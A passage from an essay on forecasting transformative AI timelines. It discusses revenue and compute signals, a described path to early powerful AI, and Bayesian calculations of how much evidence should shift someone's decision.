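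| Companies can no longer scale up training quickly just by spending more | 2027–2030 | Longer timelines, if AI hasn't already passed the critical thresholds |
| No transformative AI a few years after that slowdown | 2032 or 2034 | A better time for a general review than 2028 |

Revenue was supposed to give an earlier signal. One reader expected funding for larger systems to continue if OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales kept growing fast enough in 2025 and 2026. Todd put their combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed for two months, so the signal is less clear than it was in the summer.

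People can also watch for events that would suggest powerful AI is arriving early. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Greenblatt (2025) thought this unlikely, but described a path by which it could happen, so that people could compare events with that path and change their minds "before it is too late".

How strong the evidence must be to change someone's choice depends on their starting estimate. Someone who puts the chance that AGI is near at 20 percent should cross the 29 percent line after seeing an event that is 1.7 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Someone at 10 percent needs an event 3.8 times as likely, and someone at 0.1 percent needs one more than 400 times as likely. Now suppose someone at 60 percent learns that no company will build the 5-gigawatt system, and thinks this is four times as likely if AGI is far away. Their estimate should fall to 27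 percent, just low enough to prefer B if switching itself has no downside.

Some people have already changed their forecasts and then changed them back. One person who replied to the proposal for 2028 had predicted in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045. By 2018 they had moved away from that forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed, but they returned to it fully because of GPT-3.5. Very little that could happen by January 2028 would change their view again, but they would revise it heavily if AI was still stalled in 2035.
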